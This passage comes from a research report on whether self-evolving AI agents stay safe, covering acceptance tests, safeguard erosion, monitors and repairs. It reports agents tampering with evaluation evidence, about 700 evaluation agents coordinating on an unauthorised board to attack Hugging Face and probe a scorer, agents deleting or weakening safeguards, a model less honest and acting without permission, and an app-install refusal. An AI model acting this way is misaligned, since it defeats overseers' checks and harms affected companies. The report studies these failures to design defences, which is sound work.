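These are selected examples, and Wang and colleagues don't report how common such threads were or how often agents objected. Some also have more ordinary explanations. The religion looks like role-play, and the repeated compliment could come from a badly written bot. Agents that suggest improvements to a symbolic language may not have started using it. In one case that Wang and colleagues classify as collusion, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and others joked about it but also sensibly warned against using the key and recommended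 replacing it immediately.

The thread about destroying civilisation is harder to dismiss, because we would normally expect a model to refuse. Even so, it is evidence that self-evolution makes agents unsafe only if two things are true.

First, the agents would have to be acting on their own. Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook as a closed system without human intervention, yet they attribute a call for a strike to a user. If a person tells an agent to post a manifesto, the manifesto is evidence about that person's instructions and the agent's willingness to follow them. To tell whether the agents acted on their own, researchers would need, besides the posts, the instructions behind each account and a record of when people stepped in.

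Second, the agents would have to learn something that lasts. Wang and colleagues explain the loss of caution partly by the growing text of a thread, which can outweigh the guidelines trained into a model. A frozen agent that read the same thread could react the same way. Researchers could check for lasting changes by giving safety tests, away from Moltbook, to agents that had spent time there and to copies that never had.

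The community could still have changed, because its posts remain for later agents to read. A forum can act as a shared memory for agents that have no memory of their own. Testing this would require comparing identical frozen agents on the same forum with and without its history.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

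An evaluation normally runs a model without training it, so the agents' weights presumably did not change. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can coordinate harmfully without retraining, but not that changing a model's weights makes it unsafe.

Whether the group changed itself in some other way depends on how the agents used the board. If they only exchanged messages within a session, they were just coordinating. If they used what others had posted in earlier sessions, the board was a shared memory that the group built up without anyone's approval. The group would then count as self-evolving under this report's definition for as long as the board lasted, even if each agent was frozen.

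The number of agents involved doesn't show how the behaviour spread, either. Gong and colleagues caution that similar failures in several systems don't by themselves show that one system passed the failure to another. Agents with similar models, the same task and the same scoring may reach the same idea separately. METR judged that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and every agent in the evaluation could have had that aim. The order of the messages could show whether agents joined only after reading about the attack.

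A safe simulation could separate these explanations by running the same agents with no board, with a board wiped after every session, and with a board that keeps its contents. If the agents attacked just as often without a board, the cause would be the individual agents. If they attacked more often with the wiped board than with none, communication would be part of the cause. Any further increase with the lasting board would come from self-evolution.

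## How to decide whether a change should be accepted

A company that lets its refund agent go on learning has to decide which of the agent's changes to keep. It can't demand a proof for each change, as the Gödel machine would, so it has to rely on tests. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. State the safety property before looking at any proposed change.
2. Test the changed system in a sandbox.
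3. Compare it with the original system as well as with the latest version.
4. Accept or reject the change by a rule chosen beforehand.
5. Record where the change came from.

For the refund agent, the property might be that it pays fewer than one improper refund in 1,000 test conversations. Stating this early stops people from redefining "improper" once they have seen a version they like. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of developers grading their own safety claims. It proposes that every new capability pass machine-checkable tests chosen in advance, and that developers recheck the original safety conditions at each release.

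The sandbox protects real customers from a new version that may be worse. It should also prevent that version from altering the evidence used to judge it, because one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got a perfect score by tampering with such evidence.

Comparing each version only with the one before it allows a slow decline. If the company tolerates a loss of half a percentage point per change, 40 changes can add up to a loss of 20 points without breaking the rule. Comparing only with the original can also miss a decline. Suppose the agent has improved from 4% improper refunds to 1%, and a new change takes it back to 3%. The agent still beats the original, although the change has undone most of the progress.

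Whatever proposes changes to a system should not control the rule for accepting them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) separates proposal from acceptance because a system's self-generated feedback is noisy, and an apparent gain may be only a measurement error.

The record should include the previous version, the experience behind the change, the stored material the agent was reading when it wrote the change, and the test results. If the company later discovers that a customer lied, it can find every lesson the agent drew from that conversation.

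### What repeated testing lets through

Suppose the acceptance test wrongly passes 1% of harmful changes. The chance that it passes at least one of 200 harmful changes is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

The 200 proposals here are only the harmful ones. If one proposal in 20 is harmful, the company reaches 200 harmful ones after about 4,000 proposals, which could take only days if the agent proposes a change after every conversation. A test that wrongly passes only 0.1% of harmful changes would reduce the chance of accepting at least one of the 200 to 18%.

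Strict tests need many trials, because failures that matter can be rare. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$). So 300 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a week, it could still issue about 100 improper refunds in that time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

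A strict test also rejects some good changes. The company could require 459 trials without a failure, which would pass only 1% of the versions that fail one time in 100. But it would also have a 37% chance of rejecting a version that fails only one time in 1,000, which meets the company's standard or comes very close. The company can avoid this by allowing a few failures, but it needs more trials to be equally strict about bad versions.

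### Testing by betting

Many self-evolving agents use a much looser rule and keep any change that raises their score on a small set of questions. In *PACE*, the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026) compares this to a scientist who tests many hypotheses on the same data and believes whichever ones look good. An ordinary significance test is safer, but its guarantee holds only if the tester decides in advance how many cases to run. A tester who checks the result after every case and stops as soon as it seems significant will exceed the test's stated error rate.

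PACE is a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results. It gives the old and new versions the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. A question counts as a win if only the new version gets it right and as a loss if only the old version does. If the new version is no better, a win is no more likely than a loss.

The test then places imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of $E=1$ and bets half of its current stake on a win each time, so $E$ becomes $1.5E$ after a win and $0.5E$ after a loss. If the new version is no better, these bets don't make money on average, and a result called Ville's inequality gives

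$$\Pr(E\text{ ever reaches }20)\le \frac{1}{20}.$$

PACE accepts the change as soon as $E$ reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, since $1.5^8\approx 25.6$. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

ZayxShawn tried this on three small language models that could change only their own instructions. The main task was school mathematics, with 40 questions for deciding on changes and 120 others for checking those decisions. In one experiment, the instructions contained a harmful line that the model could remove. Accepting every change that raised the score led to about three accepted changes per run, of which 30 to 42% brought no improvement on the 120 questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement and needed about 18% fewer evaluations.

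In another experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Agents that kept every change that raised their score changed themselves 13 to 21 times per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. With PACE, no model accepted more than one change in three runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well in both experiments, so the results support requiring solid evidence for a change more than betting in particular.

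The guarantee covers each candidate separately, so PACE could still accept an average of ten out of 200 useless candidates. The guarantee also assumes each candidate's test is fair, but an agent that keeps reusing the same 40 questions may learn to propose changes that suit them. ZayxShawn acknowledges both limits.

To cover a whole run, the company could divide the 5% among all the candidates it will ever test. For instance, it could allow candidate number $t$ an error probability of

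$$\alpha_t=\frac{0.05}{t(t+1)},$$

because these never add up to more than 0.05, however many candidates there are. But the 200th candidate would then need 34 wins in a row instead of eight.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) uses simulations to estimate how often acceptance rules reject real improvements. It tests two improvements, one of 7.5 percentage points and one of 27.5. A rule that accepted any change with a higher score on 40 tasks accepted the smaller improvement 96% of the time and the larger one 100%. A betting test accepted them 2% and 77% of the time. When the simulation divided the allowed error among successive rounds, the larger improvement's chance of acceptance fell from 85% at first to 4% by round 64.

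PACE tests whether a change makes the agent more accurate, but a more accurate agent may be less safe. To test safety, the company should bet against the claim that the failure rate is 1% or more. One way is to multiply the stake by $1/0.99$ after each safe trial and lose everything after a failure. The stake reaches 20 after 299 safe trials, almost exactly the 300 from before. With smaller bets, a good version could still pass after an occasional failure. Betting lets a tester check the results at any time, but ruling out rare failures still takes many trials.

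### Checking skills before the agent saves them

Changes that are harmless on their own can conflict with each other. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that writes down skills after each round of work and reads them in later rounds. When the agent saved every skill, its success rate on 50 difficult computing tasks rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62% with 105, then fell to 50% with 179.

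In the tested alternative, a new skill must pass three checks before the agent can read it. First, a program checks its format. The agent then attempts 14 separate tasks with and without the skill, and the skill fails if it lowers the success rate. Finally, a language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Skills that pass then compete for a place in the working library, and each is added only if it improves the results of the whole set.

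After five rounds, this agent had 37 skills and solved 72% of the tasks. Removing the trial on separate tasks lowered the final score by ten points, and no longer selecting skills as a set lowered it by eight. The checks seem to have had little downside. In round two, the agent was two points behind the one that saved everything, which Shang and colleagues attribute to good skills being rejected, but two points is a single task out of 50.

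The advantage was smaller on 200 simpler tasks that neither agent had learned from, where the checked library scored 69.0% and the unchecked one 65.5%. The trials used only 14 tasks, so chance must have decided many close cases. "Harm" in this experiment also means only lower task success, so a skill that completes a task by leaking private files would do well in every check except the language model's review.

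The experiment also shows why the record of origins matters. One faulty skill, for resolving conflicting edits in git, had led the agent to write two more. Those two remained after the researchers deleted the original, and the agent kept failing four of seven git tasks. Deleting the eight harmful skills they had identified recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since the peak. Also deleting everything derived from those skills recovered 6.7 points. These differences come from only a few runs, but the explanation makes sense. Existing skill libraries don't record what an agent was reading when it wrote a skill. Restoring a saved copy of the library from round three would have undone the damage, so Shang and colleagues go too far in calling it irreversible.

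### Losing a safeguard without failing a test

Suppose the refund agent has two independent checks for fraud, and each misses 1% of fraudulent claims. Together they miss one in 10,000. Now a change removes one of them. The agent misses 100 times as many fraudulent claims as before, but a test with 50 such claims will show no failure with probability

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61.$$

If the check missing from the new version was slow or annoyed customers, that version will probably also score better at ordinary work, so the company accepts it.

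The company could expose the loss with a different test, in which it switches off the first check and sends in the same 50 claims. If the second check is still there, it should catch nearly all of them, but if it is gone, all 50 will get through.

This kind of hidden loss is what So and colleagues call masked erosion. They studied the text around a fixed model, including its instructions and notes. In their main environment, an assistant's notes sometimes contain another user's password. Four safeguards discourage the assistant from using it:

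- a label that names the owner of each note
- a rule to compare a password with the requester's own
- a check of the account after logging in
- a general warning against acting for anyone else

The researchers measured misuse for all 16 combinations of these safeguards. If $h(T)$ is the rate of harm with the set of safeguards $T$, and 5% is the highest acceptable rate, the margin of an acceptable set is

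$$m(T)=\min\{|T\setminus T'|: T'\subseteq T,\ h(T')>0.05\}.$$

The margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would make the system unacceptable. With all its safeguards in place, the system had no misuse and a margin of two. Deleting a safeguard that others backed up caused new harm in only 1.6% of the tasks with a trap, so a test with four such tasks would detect the harm about 6% of the time.

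Altogether, they ran 411 improvement loops with ten acceptance rules across two environments. Most loops lasted eight rounds, and in nearly all of them each round proposed deleting one safeguard. The rule decided by comparing the versions before and after the deletion, usually on 40 tasks of which about four contained a trap. Six loops for each of five rules gave these results in the password environment:

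| Change accepted if | Loops that became unsafe | Misuse after a switch to a weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| the score rises | 5 of 6 | 48% | 36% |
| the score rises and the batch shows no new harm | 1 of 6 | 40% | 41% |
| the score rises and an audit of 120 runs finds no new harm and an acceptable rate | 0 of 6 | 21% | 44% |
| the score rises and the system stays safe without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 4% | 37% |
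| a paired test finds a significant gain | 0 of 6 | 0.4% | 39% |

The large audit worked as a test of present behaviour, since no loop became unsafe under the original model. But five of its six final systems had a margin of only one. Many of these systems failed when the researchers swapped in the weaker model, which relied mostly on the labels naming each note's owner, so the safeguards that had looked redundant with the original model were needed with the weaker one.

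The paired test did well here because deleting a safeguard brought no real benefit, and the test accepts few changes of any kind. It did worse in the second environment, where an agent must clear old entries from a computer service without deleting ones still in use. Each task had a limit of three steps, and the safeguards used up so many of them that the agent solved only 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards, compared with 100% with none. Deleting safeguards therefore brought a large, real gain, which the paired test correctly detected, and 7 of 12 loops became unsafe.

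Testing changes on more tasks can make a system more likely to delete a safeguard that lowers task success. When the safeguard that asks an entry's owner for permission lowered task success by 15 percentage points, all six systems stayed safe under the paired test with 20 tasks. With 40 tasks, the test could detect the gain from deleting the safeguard, and all six became unsafe.

Requiring the system to stay safe even with any one safeguard removed prevented every unsafe outcome in both environments. This had no measurable downside in the password environment, but in the other environment the agent solved only 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% under the rule that accepted any higher score. Making the most important safeguard uneditable also kept every loop safe in that second environment and lowered the share of tasks solved by only about five percentage points, but people have to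 know which safeguard that is.

These experiments show how protection can disappear, but they don't measure how often it does, because the researchers deliberately proposed the deletions. When a language model freely rewrote the text to save effort, it rarely deleted a safeguard outright, but the system accepted a weakened one in about 8% of rounds. The weaker model also solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks in the password environment. Systems that had been safe under the original model stayed nearly as safe with two stronger replacements.

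### Safeguards that are present but no longer work

An acceptance test should check that a safeguard still works, not just that it is still in the file. *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (Kumar, Talreja and Jha, 2026) proposes "semantic floors", which, as So and colleagues describe them, test whether an edited safety check still behaves like a reference version. In a simulation of a similar rule, which required every new version to stay safe, no system became unsafe, but the safety margin fell to one. Such a rule catches a safeguard that has stopped working only when nothing else compensates for it, so it misses the loss of a backup.

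An experiment with GEPA, an existing program that improves instructions automatically, shows that a change can undermine a rule without altering its wording. All three final systems kept the password rules word for word, but in two of them the rewritten template for notes included an instruction for the assistant to log in with the stored passwords. The original model still followed the rules. A weaker model misused passwords in two of 40 runs with one system and five of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 before the changes. These are too few failures to estimate a rate, but the conflicting instruction is easy to see in the text.

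The acceptance test can decay in the same way. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a check on data-processing agreements that looked at whether the required clauses were present. For three releases, it passed an agreement that had all the right headings but no text under them. The researchers had tested the check on deliberately damaged documents, but their first attempts deleted the headings too, so the check caught those and appeared to work. Because nobody complains when a check passes too much, a company should regularly test its checks on cases they ought to reject, and vary how those cases are wrong.

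### When the evaluator changes too

The test may change along with the system. A company may have to update its evaluator, for example because customers have invented a new kind of fraud, and some self-evolving systems learn to evaluate themselves. A better score can then mean either that the agent improved or that the evaluator became more lenient.

To separate the two, the company can give both versions of the agent to both versions of the evaluator. Suppose these are the shares of refunds that each evaluator marks as improper:

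| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 4% | 1% |
| New agent | 7% | 2% |

The new agent scores worse than the old one under both evaluators. The measured rate still falls from 4% to 2% between the old agent with the old evaluator and the new agent with the new evaluator, but only because the evaluator changed.

The table doesn't show which evaluator is right about any particular refund. To find out, the company needs human-judged cases that neither the agent nor the evaluator has trained on. It should also compare each new evaluator with the original. If every evaluator agrees with its predecessor on 99% of cases, the fiftieth replacement could disagree with the original on half of them.

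Keeping the evaluator fixed prevents this drift but not every mistake. Gong and colleagues distinguish an evaluator whose standards change from one that was biased from the start, such as star ratings for the refund agent. They recommend tracking changes to the evaluator as part of the evolving system. In practice, the company should record which evaluator approved each change, so that it knows what to retest if that evaluator turns out to miss some kinds of errors.

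Another option is to let the evaluator become stricter but never looser. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* requires this kind of learning before a self-improving loop is attempted. This restriction stops the evaluator from gradually approving more changes, but wrongful rejections build up. If each of 50 revisions wrongly blocks 1% of the useful changes that still got through, the evaluator ends up rejecting about 39% of the useful changes it would originally have accepted. Someone outside the loop then has to decide which rules to relax.

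The agent must not be able to decide whether its own change is accepted, a requirement Wang, Dorchen and Jin call gate integrity. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) lists several ways to keep the gate out of the agent's reach, such as monitors that nobody can edit while the system runs, approval by an outside system, and limits built into the hardware, but says each has weaknesses.

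It also suggests testing whether a system can still learn a new restriction or unlearn a behaviour from a fixed number of examples. Before accepting a change, the company could give a copy of the refund agent a new rule, such as a limit of one refund per order, and see whether the copy learns to follow it from 20 examples. If 20 examples were enough before the change but not after it, the company has a reason to reject the change even if every refund in the test was correct.

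## Repairing lost safety, and changes that improve it

A company whose refund agent has started giving money away can delete the agent's memory and go back to the first version. This restores the old level of safety at once, but it also throws away everything useful the agent has learned. It is harder to restore safety through further changes that keep those benefits. If such changes succeed, the loss of safety wasn't an inherent result of change. But a repair by an outsider doesn't show that the system could have repaired itself, so it matters who set the goal of each repair and who judged the result.

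### Remedies after the fact

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for several of the failures they had found. They told the agent with a memory of past programming work to treat its memories as references and decide independently. They gave one of the self-trained models a short round of safety training. In the workflow that generates three answers and picks one, they prompted the selection step to pay attention to safety.

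| What had changed | Measure | Before evolving | After evolving | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Workflow | Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

None of the remedies fully restored the system's original safety. The memory instruction did quite well for something so easy to add, raising the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and recovering a little over a quarter of what the agent had lost. Where misleading memories had led models to make harmful choices, a similar instruction cut the average rate of those choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. The rate was zero without the memories, so the models still relied on them far too much.

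The result for safety training is inconclusive because chance could explain the differences between the models. On the 400 test requests, the repaired model gave 13 more safe answers than the unrepaired one and five fewer than the original.

The poor result for the workflow is probably the fault of the remedy. Suppose again that each of the three answers is independently a refusal with probability 0.363. The chance that at least one of them is a refusal is then

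$$1-(1-0.363)^3\approx 0.74.$$

A selecting step that always chose a refusal when one was available would therefore refuse about 74% of the malicious requests, twice as many as the original single-answer workflow. It would also refuse more harmless requests, because one needless refusal among the three answers would be enough. The same arrangement of steps can make the system much less safe or much safer, depending on which answers the selecting step is set to choose.

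Shao and colleagues propose two checks for tools that agents write themselves, but haven't tested them. A program would scan each new tool for weaknesses before the agent saves it, and a language model would check the tool again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting. The second check seems necessary, because in nearly half of the cases of unsafe tool use in their experiment, the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

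### Stopping the harm without repairing the agent

Das and colleagues tried to catch harmful outputs before they take effect. An agent's written reasoning often contains something risky, such as a claim without evidence or a private detail that the task doesn't need. The researchers had found that frozen agents corrected 72.2% of these risks before they finished reasoning, while evolved agents corrected only 53.4%.

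Das and colleagues built a monitor to detect this pattern. One program flags reasoning in which a risk develops suspiciously, another locates the passage, and a language model assesses whether the risk is still there and likely to cause harm. On 192 pieces of reasoning kept for testing, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

The monitor stopped 90.0% of the harmful outputs from agents that had changed their instructions and 88.9% from agents that had changed their memory, but only 54.8% from agents that had changed their tools. These percentages fit 9 of 10, 24 of 27 and 23 of 42 cases, so the first is a rough estimate. The weakness with tools makes sense because an agent that has written a tool that reveals booking references by default can have innocent reasoning when it calls that tool. Someone has to inspect the tool or its output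 to find the problem.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in this test, where about two in five outputs were harmful. If only 10 of every 1,000 outputs were harmful, the monitor would stop about seven of them and wrongly flag about 96 safe ones. Das and colleagues tested it only on Kimi K2.5, and it can't work when a developer hides the model's reasoning.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would only contain the damage, because the faulty rule or tool would stay in place.

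### Why failures persist after a test has found them

Finding a failure doesn't necessarily stop it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that carry out protected actions, such as opening files or publishing something with a user's consent. Each history began with a correct program, called the founder, which language models then edited over several generations, usually to make it more efficient. A separate log recorded every action, so a program couldn't pass by refusing everything.

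Suppose the founder checks with a service that it has permission before every protected action. An editor reduces the number of checks by storing the result and checking again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The new program passes every test. Later, the service lets people delegate permissions to each other. Somebody can now withdraw a permission without changing the version number, and the optimised program will keep acting on the stored result. The founder still works correctly because it checks every time.

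Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind after four generations in 72 histories, using three editors. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, 22 of 24 programs became unsafe, although they had passed all the earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to fail by not doing work that the rules allowed. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did every founder that the researchers had kept frozen.

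This is good evidence for the distinctiveness claim, since the optimised programs failed where the frozen ones didn't. But the researchers designed the new rule to break an assumption that a program might make to save money, so 22 of 24 isn't an estimate of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

When the editors kept revising the current program with the new tests, they fixed the unsafe versions promptly. The failures lasted only when the system picked programs from an archive using scores from before the rules changed.

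To see whether this happens in existing software, Zhang and colleagues ran 48 further histories with parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, and of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, an unsafe program stayed in first place under the old scores through 100 rounds of editing, even though each of those archives contained a correct program. In matched runs with updated scores, all 48 histories ended with a program that was correct on the original tests. On separate tests with new combinations of events, three of these programs were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

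Which program gets the new tests also matters. In the 72 earlier histories, testing only the program the editor would revise next left all 22 unsafe programs running. Testing the program that would run left no programs running that were unsafe on the original tests.

**No acceptable replacement.** Even when the rules haven't changed, a failure can persist if the current program and all proposed replacements fail the test. Many systems keep the current program whenever they reject a proposal, even if the current program also failed. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs to repair. In 6 cases with one model and 8 with the other, the faulty program and both proposals failed. Keeping the current program left all of these cases unsafe, while going back to the founder made them all safe. An acceptance test like the ones in the previous section therefore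 needs a rule for what to run when nothing passes.

In another experiment, three weaker editors also tried to repair 42 faulty programs. After six generations of revising the current version, 14 were still unsafe. When the editors revised the founder instead, only one was. Starting from the founder is probably easier because it still contains the check that the faulty version lacks, so the editor doesn't have to notice that something is missing. One of the three editors, however, repaired its programs whichever version it started from.

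A correct program at the end doesn't show that the earlier versions were safe. In one group of histories, all those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 began and ended with correct programs, but unsafe versions ran in between. A refund agent that handles every test correctly in March may have paid hundreds of improper refunds in February. Those refunds won't appear in the March tests, and repairing the agent doesn't recover the money. Checking whether a system stayed safe requires a record of which version was running at each stage and what it did.

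Safe selection still allowed large improvements. In the main study, which ran for 12 generations in four kinds of task, two methods ended with only correct programs. One tested every version in full before it could run. The other went back to an earlier version that passed the current tests, or paused if there was none. Both reduced the resources needed to run the programs by more than 43% on average. This figure leaves out testing, which can use more resources than are saved if a program runs only briefly.

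These results support the merely-dynamic claim, because the same faulty programs stayed in use or disappeared depending on the rules for testing and replacing them. But Zhang and colleagues had an easier job than usual, because they wrote the permission rules, started with a correct program and had tests that could detect a violation. A company whose first refund agent was already too generous would have no correct founder to restore.

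### Agents that evolve their own safeguards

All the changes described so far were made for purposes other than safety, and people then tried to limit the damage. Researchers have also built systems that change to become safer.

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and evolves the safeguards around it. These are the agent's general instructions, a bank of safety rules, a memory of unsolved failures, and a policy on when the agent may use its tools. After each round of tasks, a second model reviews what went wrong, identifies which safeguard was responsible, and proposes a small edit. The system rejects edits that look like tricks for raising the safety score. It keeps the others only if that score rises and the agent does its work at least as well as before.

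The agent evolved on 15 tasks, each with no attack and with five kinds of attack. These are the results on 185 other tasks:

| | Attack success rate | Unsafe without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 34.6% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Starting safeguards | 8.6% | 25.7% | 33.5% |
| Evolved safeguards | 5.5% | 19.8% | 47.6% |

About nine-tenths of the drop in attack success came from the starting safeguards, before any evolution. Evolution mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under attack. The starting safeguards had reduced the share it completed, but after evolution it completed a larger share than it had with no safeguards.

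People set the goal by choosing the test tasks, but GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and graded the agent's behaviour, so its grades could have been biased towards its own idea of safety. Two other results make this less worrying. Attack success fell even further, to 4.3%, when DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the edits and the grading stayed the same. On AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks graded by GPT-4o, the evolved safeguards cut the average harm score from 19.8% to 9.8%.

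One learned rule shows how much the result depends on the goal. When a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app, it tried to install one. The test counted this as unsafe, so the system learned to recommend apps but never install them. Some users would call that a sensible boundary, while others would say the agent had learned to refuse a reasonable request.

### A robot that learns from its safety filter

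Engineers often protect a robot with a filter that corrects dangerous movements just before they happen. The model controlling the robot doesn't learn from these corrections, so it keeps commanding the same movement and the filter keeps blocking it. In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up an onion near some bottles. The filter kept pulling the gripper away from the bottles, and therefore from the onion, until time ran out.

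*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes FailBank, a system that turns such corrections into training data. While the robot practises, a safety module records the corrections it would have made but doesn't intervene. FailBank then trains the model on the useful corrections and on actions that worked without correction. Training always starts from the original model, and FailBank rejects a new version that drifts too far from it or fits a fixed set of test data too poorly.

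Across ten simulated tasks, FailBank raised one model's success rate from 66.0% to 74.5% and reduced a measure of unwanted contact with other objects by 35.6%. For a second model, success rose from 47.5% to 54.4% and contact fell by 23.8%. With the usual filter, contact was slightly lower than with FailBank, but the first model succeeded only 49.1% of the time. FailBank improved both measures in only 8 of the 20 combinations of task and model.

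This is a clear case of weights changing in a way that makes a system safer and more useful, without a person approving each change. However, the designers kept both the goal and the judge fixed. The safety module never changes, and during practice it gets the exact position of every object from the simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen wouldn't have. The acceptance test limits how far the model can drift but doesn't measure contact, so the improvement in safety comes from what the module teaches. If the module taught the wrong behavior, the resulting change could still pass the test as long as it was small.

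### Automated safety researchers

Safety training of language models can also be automated. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias. In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten kinds of failure in a small model. These included deception, giving in to tricks that get around refusals, and revealing private information. The agents read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them and built on each other's results.

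The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{original score}}.$$

If a model was safe 60% of the time and training raises this to 90%, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easy tests.

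The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals for nearly every failure.

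This is strong evidence that AI-made changes can raise safety, but the agents were training other models rather than themselves. People chose the failures and the tests. A separate program scored the results, and the operating system prevented the agents from accessing the hidden test data. The monitor that checked each method for forbidden shortcuts was the least independent part of the setup, because it ran on the same model as the agents.

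The tests were also partly protected against lucky scores. In 26 of the 39 runs where agents cheated, they resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score. Only one of the 39 runs reached the top three for its failure, and it was a resubmission that scored well by luck.

The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is closer to how a laboratory would use its models to build their successors. The best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on the same simulated conversations that produced the 65% figure, and that figure was the best of more than 50 attempts. The released model's true lead is probably somewhat larger.

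Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. This is the most important question for a self-evolving system, because it will keep changing after the repair. The models that Shao and colleagues studied also got their initial caution from training, and it wore off.

Agents can't use this method on failures that nobody knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research consists of tasks with this problem, and that AI systems doing it could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. The developers would then believe that the next model was safe when it wasn't. Chen, Wen and Kirchner largely accept this. They picked failures with good tests partly for that reason, and they say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

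### Does a frozen system stay safe?

A frozen system can also become less safe over time, because attackers find new tricks and the services around it change. Qu and colleagues therefore argue for evolving safeguards, since safeguards that stay the same after release can't learn from the failures they let through.

The argument is easiest to judge with the earlier measure $J(S;Q)$, the share of tasks in $Q$ that system $S$ handles safely. Let $Q_0$ be the tasks it faces at first and $Q_t$ the tasks it faces later. Then

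$$J(S_K;Q_t)-J(S_0;Q_0)=\bigl[J(S_K;Q_t)-J(S_0;Q_t)\bigr]+\bigl[J(S_0;Q_t)-J(S_0;Q_0)\bigr].$$

The last bracket measures how a frozen system's safety changes when only the world changes, and the other measures the effect of self-change. Suppose the refund agent handles 96% of claims properly in January. By June, fraudsters have learned to forge courier emails, and a frozen copy of the agent handles 88% properly while the evolved agent handles 93%. The evolved agent is three percentage points less safe than it was in January, but five points safer than it would be without its changes.

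We have little direct evidence of how large the last bracket usually is. Qu and colleagues compared safeguards on a fixed set of attacks, so they didn't measure whether the static safeguards got worse over time. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, the frozen founder handled the main rule changes because it requested permission every time. But a separate change made every earlier program fail. That left no safe version to freeze or go back to, and the only protection was to pause until an editor had written a new program.

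So freezing a system isn't always the safe choice, as the adaptive controller also showed. But a system that doesn't change itself rarely goes without updates. Developers can leave it frozen between releases and repair it themselves when they learn of a new trick. This is slower and gives attackers more time, but someone can check each change before releasing it.

Self-evolution also helps against a new danger only if the feedback reveals that danger. A fraudster who gets an improper refund will leave a five-star rating, so an agent that learns from ratings would become more likely to grant such refunds.

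## When an approval stops covering a changed system

A safety test result applies to the version tested. Defenders of the merely-dynamic claim accept this, since they hold that change makes safety harder to verify. Suppose the refund agent completes 3,000 test conversations on Monday without an improper refund, and the company approves it. By Friday, the agent has stored thousands of new conversations, so Monday's result, while still correct for the version tested, does not cover the one now running.

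Good results don't reliably carry over to a new version, even when people make the changes. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explains that the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, was less honest about what it had done, and more often pushed ahead without asking permission. If an approval of GPT-6 Astra had automatically covered its successor, it would have covered a model that OpenAI considered unfit to release.

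An approval can also fail because people use the same system differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. An approval therefore has to state the system's intended use as well as the version it covers.

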